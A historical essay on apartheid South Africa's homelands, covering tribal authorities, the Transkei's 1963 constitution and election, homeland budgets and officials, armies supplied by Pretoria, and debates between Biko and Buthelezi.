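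The historian Ivan Evans calls the act "unclear and skeletal". Few chiefs wanted it at first. Kaiser Matanzima, a chief in the western Transkei, was one of the few there who praised it. Some members of the African middle class, including Pixley ka Isaka Seme, a founder of the ANC, also favored restoring chiefs. Seme hoped that chiefs would defend African interests and keep the young from becoming radical. Verwoerd's department shared only the second hope, but welcomed the endorsement of a well-known African leader.

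Officials had considered starting with the Zulu, whose precolonial kingdom seemed to offer a ready-made authority. But rival claims to the Zulu paramountcy in the 1940s had been hard to manage, so officials turned to the Transkei. In 1955, after promises of money and more autonomy, the Transkei's general council, the Bunga, voted almost unanimously to accept the new system. By 1957 a Transkeian Territorial Authority had replaced the Bunga.

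Hammond-Tooke thinks the Bunga voted itself out of existence because the chiefs and headmen among its members expected to gain power and, as paid officials of the Native Affairs Department, were reluctant to oppose it. Butler and colleagues suggest that some members hoped to enlarge the new body's powers over time. Both explanations could hold even if the change had little public support. Hammond-Tooke also pointed out that government officials contradicted themselves by dismissing the Bunga as unrepresentative of the Transkei's people and then treating its vote as proof of what those people wanted.

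The new authorities took over routine work from white commissioners, including maintaining roads and fences and screening applicants for social services. They also channeled workers to the state labor bureaus, which gave men who needed contracts another reason to stay on good terms with their chiefs.

After about six years, magistrates throughout the Transkei were reporting that the system did not work. Few people came to authority meetings, and many went on settling disputes in informal local courts. Bribery was a common complaint, and Hammond-Tooke often heard people say, "The Chiefs are killing us." By custom, people had thanked a chief or headman with a cow or a smaller animal after receiving a favor. Under colonial rule they began to pay beforehand, so a headman could promise the same plot to several families and keep a gift from each. Chiefs and headmen were poorly paid, which encouraged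 the practice.

Elsewhere the system spread slowly. In late 1965, according to Butler and colleagues, 102 tribes in Natal had asked for tribal authorities, while 137 were opposed or indifferent.

### The British territories and the act of 1959

The Promotion of Bantu Self-Government Act of 1959 made these local bodies the basis for future states. It divided Africans into eight "national units" by language and culture, and appointed a white commissioner-general to represent Pretoria in each. The act let the government transfer lawmaking powers to the units when it chose. It also ended the remaining African representation in the white parliament. It did not define self-government, set a timetable for it or increase the share of elected members, and the government could still rule the reserves by decree.

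Evans argues that British policy forced the government to act. Britain still ruled Basutoland, Bechuanaland and Swaziland, three territories in or beside South Africa known as the High Commission Territories. When Britain announced self-government for them in 1959, South Africa hurried its own act through parliament. Because Britain was preparing small, poor territories for self-government, Pretoria could present the Transkei as a similar case. The Transkei compared well with Basutoland and Swaziland in size, which encouraged ministers to hope that other countries would accept it.

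Other historians credit Verwoerd, who became prime minister in 1958, with more of the initiative. Butler and colleagues mention unrest at home, hostility abroad and Verwoerd's own ideology. The British announcement probably explains the haste of the 1959 act better than its content, since the act extended an existing hierarchy of chiefs.

Dividing Africans into nations also let ministers claim that the white nation was larger than any African one. Whites were a small minority beside all Africans, but ministers could now compare them with one African nation at a time. By 1970 the claim was untrue, because both the Xhosa and the Zulu outnumbered whites.

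### Revolts in Sekhukhuneland and Pondoland

The new authorities had to carry out the government's betterment schemes. A chief who had once argued with officials about culling cattle or moving homesteads now had to enforce these measures himself, so opposition to the schemes merged with opposition to the chiefs.

The best-known revolts broke out in 1958 in Sekhukhuneland, in the northern Transvaal, and in 1960 in eastern Pondoland, in the Transkei. In both places, many families lived on migrant wages and modest farming, and they stood to lose land and grazing. Evans stresses that they also wanted to keep chiefs accountable to their communities. They were not rejecting chieftainship itself. Migrants carried political ideas between town and countryside, and the revolts had links to African nationalist and communist networks.

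Women often led the public protests because the schemes threatened their fields and the government was beginning to make women carry passes. In the 1940s and 1950s, women in the area that became Lebowa cut the fences of state-owned farms and plowed the land, often with the support of local chiefs. In Pondoland, however, the men who led the rebel movement excluded women from its decisions.

Some chiefs took their people's side, others joined the government, and many tried to satisfy both, which the historian Shula Marks called the "politics of the tightrope". The government usually removed chiefs it could not win over. In the Transkei in these years, attackers killed several chiefs and headmen who had cooperated with the government, and others received threats.

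In June 1960 police fired on a meeting at Ngquza Hill in Pondoland and killed eleven people. Mass arrests followed. Late that year the government issued emergency regulations for the Transkei, which allowed detention without trial and required official permission for most meetings of more than ten people. The regulations were still in force in 1976, when the Transkei became nominally independent.

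Unrest continued beyond Pondoland. In February 1963, the newspaper report *Transkei Battle* described fighting in Matanzima's home district between his men, backed by police, and a large group thought to belong to Poqo, an armed African nationalist movement. The group had first attacked a headman, who called on Matanzima for help. The Transkei held its first general election nine months later, under the emergency regulations.

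### The Transkei constitution of 1963

In 1960 Matanzima asked Pretoria to make the Transkei a locally controlled African state. In April 1961, eleven days after Verwoerd said that foreign pressure might lead South Africa to consider independence for the homelands, a member of the Territorial Authority proposed self-government, apparently to the surprise of officials. A committee with a majority of officials then drafted a constitution, which the Territorial Authority approved in 1962 despite widespread opposition in the Transkei.

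The white parliament passed the Transkei Constitution Act in 1963. Hansard shows how little the people affected could influence the details. One clause transferred all African civil servants in the Transkei from South African employment to the new government, without asking them. Opposition members said these employees were worried about their salaries. The minister replied that it was "their own Government" and that South Africa would otherwise have to discharge them. The National Party cut off debate on another clause, about the future of the Transkei's white towns, by 82 votes to 38.

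The constitution divided power as follows.

| The Transkei could make laws on | Pretoria kept control of |
|---|---|
| Education and agriculture | Defense and foreign affairs |
| Local police and courts | National police and internal security |
| Local public works | National roads, railways, harbors and posts |
| Direct taxes | Currency, banking and customs |
| Welfare, liquor and district councils | Immigration and changes to the constitution |

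Even on subjects in the first column, a bill became law only if the state president assented to it. The state president had replaced the governor-general in 1961 and, like him, acted on the cabinet's advice. The new government also depended on Pretoria to cover its deficit.

Still, the assembly had some real authority. Official policy required African children to learn in their mother tongue, a principle that Afrikaner nationalists considered almost sacred. Matanzima's government introduced teaching in English from Standard III, about the fifth year of school, and Pretoria let the decision stand.

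### Forty-five elected members and sixty-four chiefs

The assembly had 109 members. Adult men and women who were citizens of the Transkei, including those living elsewhere in South Africa, elected 45 of them. The other 64, four paramount chiefs and 60 chiefs, sat by right of office. The electorate was much broader than the Bunga's, and no white magistrates sat in the assembly. But elected members held 41 percent of the seats, whereas members sent by the district councils had held 72 percent (78 of 108) in the Bunga.

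A majority required 55 votes. The chiefs had 64, so they could form one without any elected members. A party that won every elected seat would still need the support of ten chiefs.

Two candidates for chief minister dominated the election of November 1963. Matanzima supported separate development and an all-African Transkei. Victor Poto, paramount chief of western Pondoland, wanted a multiracial Transkei in which whites could stay and invest. He also wanted to move the chiefs to an upper house and let voters elect the main chamber. According to the CIA, 68 percent of voters took part.

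Most of the winning candidates supported Poto, but on December 6 the assembly chose Matanzima as chief minister by 54 votes to 49. Voters had elected members from their districts and had not voted directly for chief minister, although Time magazine reported that they had given Poto an overwhelming majority of their votes.

The exact division is uncertain because the ballot was secret and the parties formed only afterward. Uys (1963), in *Chiefs and Balances*, estimated that about 33 of the 45 elected members and about 16 of the 64 chiefs supported Poto. These add up to Poto's 49 votes, so Uys may have calculated the number of chiefs by subtraction. If the other twelve elected members all voted for Matanzima, the votes divided as follows.

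| | Elected members | Chiefs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poto | 33 | 16 | 49 |
| Matanzima | 12 | 42 | 54 |
| No valid vote | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| All members | 45 | 64 | 109 |

By this count, more than three-quarters of Matanzima's votes came from chiefs. A year later, *Two Significant Election Results*, an article in the anti-apartheid magazine *Liberal Opinion*, said his majority depended on 36 chiefs. That figure includes only chiefs from six constituencies where voters strongly rejected his policy, which may explain why it is lower. By either count, Matanzima could not have governed without the chiefs.

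It is less clear what the voters had rejected. Uys concluded that more than two-thirds of them had rejected apartheid, but he inferred this from seats, and a party can win two-thirds of the seats with a smaller share of the vote. Hammond-Tooke thought that the real issue was whether elected members or chiefs should govern, and that the argument over multiracialism obscured it. A January 1964 article reproduced by South African History Online likewise criticized newspapers for reducing the election to a vote on whether whites could stay in the Transkei. On any of these readings, the voters had turned down Pretoria's preferred candidate.

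### Pressure on the chiefs

Uys expected Poto's party to force open votes in the assembly, so that people could see how their chiefs voted and put pressure on them. Matanzima, as chief minister, could put more pressure on the chiefs to vote the other way, since he now appointed and paid chiefs and headmen.

He used this position in a by-election in Gcalekaland in November 1964. *Two Significant Election Results* reports that he wrote to chiefs and headmen there, asking them to see that their people supported his candidate, Paul Majavu. The area's paramount chief also endorsed Majavu. An independent who claimed to support Poto's policies also ran, and some people suspected that Matanzima's side had put him up to split the opposition vote. Before the poll, Matanzima said the result would call for the resignation of Poto's party, which he accused of having no mandate.

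Poto's candidate, Moses Dumalisile, beat Majavu by nearly 7,500 votes. The magazine was hardly neutral, but this margin is better evidence of public opinion than the general election result, because the candidates now belonged to parties with known policies. The chiefs' support made little difference at the polls, but it mattered a great deal in the assembly. Matanzima did not resign, and he was still in office when the Transkei became nominally independent twelve years later.

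### Bophuthatswana and the later constitutions

The Bantu Homelands Constitution Act of 1971 let Pretoria create assemblies for the other homelands by proclamation, without a separate act of parliament for each. Bophuthatswana's constitution followed in 1972. Voters elected 24 of the 72 members of its assembly, an even smaller share than in the Transkei. Regional and tribal authorities designated the other 48, mostly chiefs and headmen. Only a chief could become chief minister.

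Lucas Mangope, the chief who led the government, defended the large number of designated members. He said general elections were unknown in Tswana tradition and that people had to move gradually from the known to the unknown. His main rival, Tidimane Pilane, was also a chief but wanted voters to elect the whole assembly.

Chief Mangope's party won 20 of the 24 elected seats in 1972, eight of them unopposed, so he did not need the designated members to overrule the electorate. In the contested districts, his party received 268,000 votes to 101,800 for Pilane's, though these figures do not measure support among people who did not vote.

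Only 4,661 of 50,000 registered urban voters went to the polls. Turnout was 45 percent in the rural districts and 15 percent in Pretoria. Butler and colleagues also report that about 400,000 of 800,000 possible voters took part, which is inconsistent with these lower rates. They may have counted votes instead of people, since each district elected two members.

Some city residents stayed away because they rejected separate development. Others could not afford to lose a day's pay or feared the paperwork. To register, a voter had to have his reference book, or pass, stamped. Officials promised not to expel anyone for voting, but many residents remained anxious.

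Even a popular chief minister such as Mangope depended on Pretoria. In 1974 he fell out with two of his ministers, Herman Maseloane and James Toto. The assembly supported him by 60 votes to 7, but the constitution did not let him dismiss a minister. He had to ask the state president, and Pretoria left both men in the cabinet for about a year. In April 1975 a proclamation gave him the power of dismissal, and both men left the cabinet within four days.

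In 1975 Lebowa's government proposed a separate house of chiefs and a properly elected legislature, much as Poto had wanted in the Transkei. Pretoria refused. A homeland could not change the balance between chiefs and elected members without Pretoria's consent, and this was one of the few constitutional questions on which Pretoria plainly withheld it.

In the Transkei, turnout fell from 68 percent in 1963 to 43 percent in 1976. The CIA attributed such declines to disappointment with homeland governments that could neither improve the economy nor change Pretoria's policies. Repression also played a part, since police had arrested Transkei opposition leaders two months before the 1976 election. The drop was greatest among city residents. In Bophuthatswana's 1982 election, fewer than 130 of the roughly 250,000 Soweto residents assigned its citizenship, a total that included children, voted at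 the township's three polling places.

Venda's chief minister, Patrick Mphephu, relied on chiefs more openly. The CIA reported that he filled the legislature with loyal chiefs to keep control of it and that he detained or expelled several opposition members.

### Mamdani's account of the chief

In *Citizen and Subject* (1996), the political scientist Mahmood Mamdani argued that colonial states in Africa ruled town and countryside differently. In the towns, civil law gave rights to citizens, who at first were almost all white. In the countryside, the state governed Africans as subjects, each belonging to a tribe with its own customary law and chief. The chief made local rules, enforced them and judged those who broke them. Mamdani compared this fusion of powers to a clenched fist and called the system "decentralized despotism". He considered apartheid a form of ordinary colonial rule rather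 than something unique to South Africa.

In South Africa, a chief could hold court under the 1927 act, govern with councillors he had helped to choose under the 1951 act, and vote on laws in a homeland assembly. He often allotted land as well, so someone who had quarreled with him might face him as landlord, judge and legislator. The legal limits on his power came mostly from the government above him, through appeals to a white commissioner and the threat of dismissal.

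Evans, too, emphasizes how much apartheid owed to British methods of rule. But Hammond-Tooke observed in 1964 that most of Britain's former African territories had just replaced indirect rule with elected governments, while the Transkei was giving chiefs more power after some sixty years of rule by magistrates. The fused powers Mamdani describes were a recent creation in parts of the Transkei, where conquest had removed the chiefs a century earlier and the government had to group villages under headmen who took turns as chairman.

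During the revolts, some chiefs defied the state, and rebels wanted to make chiefs accountable again instead of abolishing them. Both facts are hard to explain if chiefs were simply instruments of the state. Mamdani allowed for this, arguing that ethnic communities could be a basis for revolt as well as for colonial control. His account also explains why resistance by individual chiefs seldom lasted, since the government could replace them. He says less about how ordinary people used ethnic politics for their own purposes.

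### Ethnic movements from below

The 1959 act did not provide for a separate Ndebele homeland in the Transvaal. KwaNdebele came about later, partly because people needed somewhere to live as farmers evicted Ndebele families, officials cleared "black spots", and Bophuthatswana persecuted people who were not Tswana. The historian Sekibakiba Lekgoathi, whose work Evans summarizes, finds that Ndebele migrants and chiefs also campaigned to define their own identity and disputed the government's ideas of what it meant to be Ndebele. Chiefs had a practical reason to do this, since an ethnic claim could bring land and state money.

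Chief Mopeli, the head of government in Qwaqwa, invited people of various language groups to settle there, since more residents meant more followers and patronage. Sotho speakers from Thaba 'Nchu, a district under Mangope's rule, moved there hoping for a secure place to live. Evans describes Mangope's government as chauvinistically Tswana and says it marginalized minorities, although the CIA praised Mangope's human rights record in 1983. For many of these families, access to a house and a plot probably mattered more than living in a Sotho homeland.

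Colonial conquest had largely displaced the Ciskei's chiefs, and the territory's leader, Lennox Sebe, fabricated his own claim to a chieftaincy. He first appealed to the Rharhabe, a branch of the Xhosa, and then promoted a "Ciskeian" nationality that the historian Jeff Peires calls "wholly bogus". People in the Ciskei and the Transkei spoke the same language, and the two territories were separate mainly because Pretoria would not make white farmers give up the land between them. In KwaZulu, by contrast, Mangosuthu Buthelezi could draw on memories of a real kingdom.

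KaNgwane shows how changeable ethnic politics could be. It was created partly because people had campaigned for a Swazi homeland inside South Africa. In 1982 Pretoria announced that it would hand KaNgwane and part of KwaZulu to Swaziland, an internationally recognized Swazi kingdom. Most of those affected strongly opposed the transfer, largely because they would lose their South African citizenship. Their opposition suggests that ethnic loyalty had not been the main reason for the campaign. KaNgwane's government fought the transfer, and that November Pretoria settled out of court and backed down.

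## Budgets, officials and soldiers supplied by Pretoria

KaNgwane's government could defeat Pretoria's plan to transfer the territory to Swaziland, but no homeland could fund itself. Homeland governments relied on Pretoria for most of their money and nearly all their senior officials, and those with armies relied on it for officers and weapons. The constitutions reserved some powers to Pretoria, and this dependence limited how homelands could use the powers they had. For example, a government with legal control of its schools still needed Pretoria's money to pay teachers.

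### Where Bophuthatswana's money came from

In fiscal year 1975/76, shortly before its nominal independence, Bophuthatswana expected revenue of R45.2 million. The table is based on budget estimates that Butler and colleagues collected.

| Source | Rand | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory grant from Pretoria | 23.5 million | 52% |
| Additional grant from Pretoria | 13.9 million | 31% |
| Local taxes and levies | 4.3 million | 10% |
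| Township rents | 2.0 million | 4% |
| Other local income | 1.5 million | 3% |

The statutory grant mainly covered what Pretoria had been spending on each service when it handed the service over. The white parliament decided the additional grant every year.

Most local tax came from fixed charges on each person, which took as much from a poor family as from a rich one. The assembly had recently added a tax of R2.50 a head. If every Tswana assigned to the homeland had paid it, wherever they lived, it would have raised about R4.25 million, less than a tenth of the budget. The homeland government expected to raise R1.2 million and needed Pretoria's help to collect the tax from people living in white areas.

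Bophuthatswana could not tax the white-owned mines on its land. Mine production grew sixfold in three years, and by 1971/72 mining made up 43 percent of the territory's total output. Few Tswana worked in these mines. Africans in the homeland earned only about half the value of its total output, and Butler and colleagues think much of the rest went to the mining companies and their white employees.

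A 1975 law credited the homelands with the taxes that companies paid in their areas, along with some customs and sales duties. Pretoria still collected this money. In Bophuthatswana's accounts for 1975/76, the change moved about R10.5 million from the additional grant to the statutory grant and left the total from Pretoria unchanged. But it made the budget easier to plan, since less of it depended on a yearly vote.

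The homeland's own revenue nearly doubled between 1972/73 and 1975/76, but fell from 25 to 17 percent of its budget. In KwaZulu the share fell from about 32 to 19 percent. Pretoria was handing over more services, including a whole health department in Bophuthatswana, and sending the money to run them, so the homeland governments became more dependent on grants as they took on more work.

### Whose money was it?

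In its 1983 handbook, the CIA estimated that Pretoria supplied about two-thirds of the homelands' funds on average, but three-quarters for the Transkei and up to 80 percent for the Ciskei, among others with higher shares. Bophuthatswana and KwaZulu each got more than 80 percent of their funds from Pretoria in 1975/76, well above the CIA's average. Part of the difference may be due to accounting, since a homeland could count the company taxes credited to it after 1975 either as a grant or as its own revenue.

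Homeland leaders answered the complaint that white taxpayers were supporting the homelands by saying that their migrants paid about as much tax in white areas as Pretoria sent back, and the CIA agreed. A man from Lebowa who worked in Johannesburg, for example, paid sales tax there, and the money went to Pretoria. A full account would also have to subtract what the government spent on migrants in town, but the leaders' reply is still a good answer to the complaint.

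Homeland leaders did not control the taxes their migrant workers paid. Pretoria returned the money as a grant, so it could decide how much to return and when. If the taxes had gone straight to a homeland treasury, its government could have spent them without asking anyone.

Butler and colleagues warned that Pretoria might cut the budget of a homeland that became too independent, though they did not expect it to do so lightly. There is little sign of such punishment in the 1970s. KwaZulu's grants more than tripled between 1972/73 and 1975/76 while its leader, Mangosuthu Buthelezi, publicly attacked apartheid. Lebowa's chief minister, Cedric Phatudi, accused Pretoria of favoring homelands that would accept independence. Yet Pretoria paid nearly three-quarters of Lebowa's operating budget from 1975 to 1979, a larger share than most homelands received according to CIA figures, and then raised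 the amount. The threat of a cut might still have made leaders careful.

Pretoria also controlled access to other donors and insisted that foreign aid pass through its own channels. When it refused to build Buthelezi an office at Mahlabatini, where he lived, a Lutheran church in West Germany paid for one. Swiss churches then offered him a secretary, but Pretoria would not give her a residence permit. In 1976 it refused a visa to an Oxfam official who was coming to run a development project in KwaZulu.

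### Why no independent tax base grew

The homelands had little paid work and few shops or factories to tax. In 1973 Bophuthatswana's residents earned R38 million inside the territory, while commuters brought in R94.5 million and migrants earned another R30.5 million. Across the homelands as a whole, most wage earners also worked outside.

Homeland residents spent much of their wages outside the homelands, which economists called "leakage". Commuters usually shopped in white or Indian stores near the bus and train stations before going home. The CIA estimated that people in the Ciskei spent as much as 80 percent of their wages outside the territory.

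A simple example shows the effect on local business. Suppose that workers earn R100, and that everyone spends 80 percent of their income outside the homeland and the rest inside it. Local traders first receive R20. They spend R4 of this with other local people, who spend 80 cents locally, and so on:

20 + 4 + 0.80 + 0.16 + ... = 25

If people spent only 20 percent outside, the same R100 would produce local sales of R80 + R64 + R51.20 + ..., or R400 in total. With leakage as high as the Ciskei's, even a large rise in migrants' pay would create few local businesses for a homeland government to tax.

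The Tomlinson Commission had advised creating more jobs inside the homelands, which would have helped. It studied the reserves for four years from 1950 and concluded that farming could not support everyone who would live there. Its report, which Evans dates to 1955, called for heavy state investment in agriculture and industry. The commission also wanted to let white firms invest in the reserves.

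Verwoerd, the minister responsible, rejected the commission's spending plan and also refused to let white firms into the homelands. He preferred factories in the white border areas. The government did not let the firms in until 1969, and then only as "agents" on contracts that provided for Africans to take over eventually.

Butler and colleagues think the commission's plan would have had a good chance of making a difference if the government had acted on it at once. Evans doubts that any such plan could have overcome the inequalities that conquest and white rule had created. The commission also underestimated how fast the homelands' population would grow, so its plan would probably have fallen short. But the government's refusal kept factories out of the homelands for about fifteen years, while industry elsewhere in South Africa was expanding.

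The government offered firms generous terms to move to the border areas. They could borrow at 2 to 7 percent, deduct part of their African workers' wages from taxable income, claim moving costs and get rebates on rail freight. When they bid for government contracts, they could charge up to 10 percent more than their competitors. Official figures credited the program with about 92,000 African jobs by the end of 1973. But the economist Bell calculated that about 64,000 of the 87,500 jobs created in the 1960s would have appeared anyway, which leaves a little over 2,000 a year due to the program. A homeland could not tax these factories even if it had housed and educated their workers.

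Babelegi, in the part of Bophuthatswana north of Pretoria, was the best-known industrial park inside the homelands. By March 1974 it had 56 firms with 5,559 African employees, about half of them in textiles, clothing and leather. Dimbaza, the resettlement site in the Ciskei, got factories after the 1974 film *Last Grave at Dimbaza* showed audiences abroad how children were dying there. Evans notes that these factories paid very low wages but gave women a rare chance to earn money of their own.

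By the early 1980s incentives were producing only about 2,500 jobs a year in the homelands, while 100,000 people joined the labor force there. Firms disliked the poor facilities, high transport costs and lack of raw materials. More generous incentives would have been very expensive. One estimate from the mid-1970s put the cost of creating a border job at R8,500. At that price, jobs for the 105,000 people then entering the homeland labor force each year would have cost about R890 million annually. In 1975/76 the homeland governments, the state land trust and the development corporations spent R530 million in total.

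Bophuthatswana did better than the other homelands. It had platinum and other minerals, and many of its people could commute to jobs around Pretoria. Its nominal independence also let it allow gambling, which was illegal in South Africa, so South Africans crossed the border to visit the casino at Sun City. According to the Los Angeles Times' *If You Won One, Would You Keep It?* (1987), gambling brought large revenues to both Bophuthatswana and the Transkei. This income, too, came from South African customers, and it depended on South Africa keeping its own ban.

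### White officials in "vacant" posts

Seconded officials were white South African civil servants or officers lent to homeland governments. In 1975/76 Bophuthatswana had 199 of them among 8,808 government employees, and KwaZulu had 385 among 7,082. Despite their small numbers, they held most of the senior posts. In Bophuthatswana's interior department they filled 16 of the 23 highest positions, and every engineer and surveyor in the homeland's works department was white. In KwaZulu, 18 of the 24 magistrates were white. Many seconded officials also sat in on cabinet and assembly meetings.

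Officially, posts held by white officials were "vacant" until qualified Africans could fill them. One commentator joked that an African's training lasted as long as it took the white officeholder to retire. In several of KwaZulu's technical services, the ratio of black to white staff did not change from year to year. Qualified candidates were scarce, and the University of Zululand produced only 25 science graduates in the ten years before 1973. But Pretoria, which had run African education since the 1950s, was largely responsible for this shortage. Butler and colleagues also suspected that Pretoria kept out some Africans who could have done the work, partly because white South Africans would rarely accept an African as their superior.

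A new budgeting method gave white planners more influence. From 1969 a research office of the Bantu Investment Corporation, the state body that financed business in the homelands, developed a system that sorted spending by goals such as creating jobs, settling people and building infrastructure. Its budgets were several hundred pages long. Neither the African ministers nor the white officials who ran their departments could fully follow them, and nobody was training Africans to use the system.

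Pretoria's first priority was jobs inside the homelands, to keep people out of the cities, while homeland leaders cared more about schools, housing and land. White planners considered their own choices technical and complained that the Africans' choices were "too political".

### Did salaries buy loyalty?

Self-government created government jobs for Africans and let homeland ministers hand out trading licenses, building contracts and business opportunities. In a 1977 study of who had gained from the Transkei's independence, the political scientist Roger Southall described the chiefs, officials and civil servants as a "collaborationist" middle class whose politics followed from their dependence on the state.

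Social historians later objected that this left people too little choice. Evans draws on Southall and the historian Laura Phillips's 2020 thesis on Lebowa to describe a small, politically connected business class whose influence outlasted the homelands. This supports Southall's view of how some people got rich, but if this class kept its influence after 1994, its interests cannot have depended entirely on Pretoria.

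Southall's argument works best for people at the top, who profited enough to have good reason to defend the system. At independence Pretoria bought white businesses and other property in the Transkei and gave them to the new government, which sold many of them to ministers and their friends for a tenth of their market value. In 1985 the government bought 1,884 expensive Austrian tractors. More than 220 disappeared from the records, and many others were sold cheaply to associates of the ruling Matanzima brothers, who kept the government license plates to get free fuel. The Los Angeles Times reported that a commission funded by Pretoria put the losses from the brothers' graft and mismanagement at $35 million or more.

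Most employees gained much less. Bophuthatswana's education department grew from 602 people to 5,888 in a single year, but 5,279 of them were teachers who had probably moved over from Pretoria's payroll to do the same work as before. The pay was also not good enough to keep skilled people. KwaZulu's education minister complained of a "brain drain" to commerce, industry and other countries.

Traders had reasons for both loyalty and resentment. By March 1974 the Bantu Investment Corporation had made 1,577 loans to Africans in the homelands, worth R11 million, mostly to shopkeepers and other small businesses. Shopkeepers who borrowed needed the goodwill of the officials who had arranged their loans. But for years the corporation barred Africans from owning more than one business, and Tswana borrowers reportedly resented its close supervision.

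On this evidence, patronage probably bought real loyalty from a fairly small group. Many others obeyed because they could not afford to lose their pay. Some civil servants later went on strike against homeland governments.

### Land as a reward for independence

Pretoria could also offer land. A leader who obtained more of it could give followers fields and house sites, and could claim to have won back land that whites had taken. In 1975, a year before the Transkei's independence, Pretoria transferred the districts of Glen Grey and Herschel to it from the Ciskei, another homeland.

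In the Ciskei, Lennox Sebe held out for more land, a better financial deal and continued South African citizenship for his people. He thought he had secured all three when independence came in December 1981. A year later, the territory had received only a little land, and its people had lost their South African citizenship. A private poll before independence had found that about 90 percent of residents opposed it. The CIA concluded that independence mainly benefited Sebe and his political allies.

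Lucas Mangope had made a similar complaint in 1977, saying that Pretoria had tricked him into accepting independence for Bophuthatswana before settling the questions of citizenship and scattered territory. In 1979 an official report proposed joining Bophuthatswana into one piece, at an estimated cost of $1.2 billion to $3.6 billion. White landowners objected, the economy weakened, and the CIA thought the plan would not be carried out.

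These leaders had the most bargaining power before independence, when Pretoria still wanted them to accept it. T. K. Mopeli of Qwaqwa seems to have understood this. He would accept independence only if Pretoria first gave him Thaba 'Nchu, which would have roughly doubled his territory. But Mangope, who governed the district, refused to give it up.

### Police and armies

Homeland police worked closely with their South African counterparts and enforced similar laws. Within a year of independence, the Transkei had made it treason to suggest openly that it was not truly independent.

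Only the four nominally independent homelands had armies. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era abuses after white rule ended, described how South Africa built them. The Transkei's army had 254 men at independence in 1976, and all its officers were white South Africans on secondment. In Bophuthatswana, about thirty South African officers and sergeants set out to train 221 men in time for the independence ceremonies, and the South African army donated the equipment. A former South African brigadier later commanded this force, and another became Bophuthatswana's minister of defense. One analyst considered the force in effect a unit of South Africa's regional command.

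South Africa had a particular interest in Venda, which lay close to Zimbabwe and Mozambique. In 1978, a year before Venda's independence, South Africa cut a strip of land along the Limpopo River out of the territory, and it kept its own troops inside Venda afterward. According to the TRC, at least 39 seconded South Africans held leading positions in Venda's enlarged army. One of the army's units fought on South Africa's side in the war in Namibia and Angola.

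The Ciskei was a partial exception because Charles Sebe, the president's brother, commanded its forces and was not on loan from South Africa. In theory this gave Pretoria less control, but Sebe had spent about twenty years in South Africa's security services and probably still worked closely with them.

The other six homelands had no armies. South Africa recruited their men into its own ethnic battalions, such as one for Zulus and another for Swazis, which served under its regional commanders. Buthelezi called for a KwaZulu army during a school boycott in 1980 but did not get one.

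### The Transkei's break with Pretoria

In April 1978 the Transkei broke off diplomatic relations with South Africa. Kaiser Matanzima had repeatedly asked for more land, and Pretoria had just decided to put East Griqualand, a neighboring district he claimed, into the white-run province of Natal. He also renounced the Transkei's non-aggression pact with South Africa and expelled all 27 South African advisers to his army, which had 320 men.

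The Transkei still depended on South Africa for weapons, so Pretoria did not need to invade it or depose its leader. The two governments soon exchanged trade representatives with full diplomatic immunity. Without the advisers, the army's discipline deteriorated quickly. Senior officers were accused of trying to defraud the government of R3 million and of taking part in an attempted police coup in 1980.

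Matanzima's government replaced the South African officers with veterans of the white Rhodesian army, hired through a private company. Ron Reid-Daly, who had commanded the Selous Scouts, a Rhodesian special forces unit, took charge and brought in about 35 former colleagues. His group had close links with South African military intelligence, and the TRC thought the South African army had probably approved the arrangement.

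The more serious problem was the financial crisis that the break caused. By 1980 the Transkei had restored relations. The official reason was Pretoria's willingness to discuss land again, but the TRC considered the financial crisis at least as important. In April 1980 South Africa transferred R118 million to the Transkei.

The payment also ended a deal with Nigeria, which Pretoria considered hostile. Nigeria was to lend money for a harbor and for training the army and police, and to have a military presence in the Transkei. Matanzima therefore had some freedom to act. He defied Pretoria for about two years and stayed in power, and the prospect of Nigerian soldiers on South Africa's border may have made Pretoria more willing to pay. But he could not gain lasting independence. His army received R50 million from a South African loan fund in 1982/83, along with another R30 million to prepare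 it to fight insurgents.

The Transkei's politicians still worried about the grant years later. In 1987, after the corruption scandal had driven out Matanzima's brother George, the prime minister, parliament met to consider new measures against graft. Victor Mditshwa, a member, told the Los Angeles Times that if parliament did nothing, "we could be squeezed financially" by South Africa.

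## How Pretoria lost control of the homelands

Homeland governments had little power, and Black opponents of apartheid disagreed about whether anyone could use them against Pretoria. Steve Biko, who called the homelands a fraud, wrote in 1972 that Africans should refuse any part in them. He argued that the government already knew what Africans wanted and had designed the homelands to keep them from getting it. He compared a leader who took office to fight from within to a man who accepts the unloaded one of his enemy's two guns and then challenges him to a duel.

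Biko was willing to believe some homeland leaders meant well. He wrote that Mangosuthu Buthelezi of KwaZulu could easily have been his own leader, which made Buthelezi's speeches against apartheid more worrying to him. Pretoria could use the speeches abroad as proof that Africans were free to speak, and people at home might sit back and wait for their leaders to win something. Biko also objected that the policy split one claim to the whole country into eight separate struggles over 13 percent of it.

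Buthelezi answered that the policy would have gone ahead without him. *Inkatha and KwaZulu*, an admiring account of his movement, reports that he told a British parliamentary committee in 1986 that the 1951 law was already in force when he became a chief. He said that by taking office he could at least refuse nominal independence and so keep his people's South African citizenship. He added that Albert Luthuli, the ANC president who won the Nobel Peace Prize, had urged him to become a chief. That advice has little bearing on the homelands of the 1970s, since Luthuli died in 1967, three years before Buthelezi headed any government in KwaZulu.

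The events of the 1970s support Biko's view of talking to Pretoria. Evans recounts that homeland leaders planned to act as a bloc, refuse independence and bargain for a share of power. Kaiser Matanzima of the Transkei and Lucas Mangope of Bophuthatswana both supported this plan before taking independence. When Matanzima proposed changes to influx control in 1975, Prime Minister John Vorster dismissed them. Refusing independence gave homeland governments more leverage than talking did, because Pretoria wanted them to ask for independence.

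### KwaZulu refuses independence and takes Pretoria's weapons

KwaZulu had more people assigned to it than any other homeland, and Buthelezi's refusal to accept independence kept them South African citizens. In 1982 his government went to court and blocked KwaZulu's part of the planned land transfer to Swaziland. No homeland became independent after the Ciskei did in 1981. The TRC reports that officials blamed this partly on the South African Black Alliance, a loose group of parties that Buthelezi led.

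Gavin Relly, chairman of the Anglo American Corporation, called Buthelezi "the anvil on which apartheid ultimately faltered". Relly was not a neutral judge, since Buthelezi opposed sanctions and wanted foreign investment. But The Conversation's *Mangosuthu Gatsha Buthelezi* describes recent archival work by the historians Houldsworth and Tillmanns, who also conclude that he fundamentally opposed apartheid.

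The exiled ANC at first thought so too, and encouraged its supporters to join Inkatha, the Zulu movement that Buthelezi had revived. The two sides fell out at a meeting in London in October 1979. Buthelezi rejected the ANC's armed struggle and its call for sanctions, and believed that the ANC wanted Inkatha to be its surrogate inside the country, according to the TRC.

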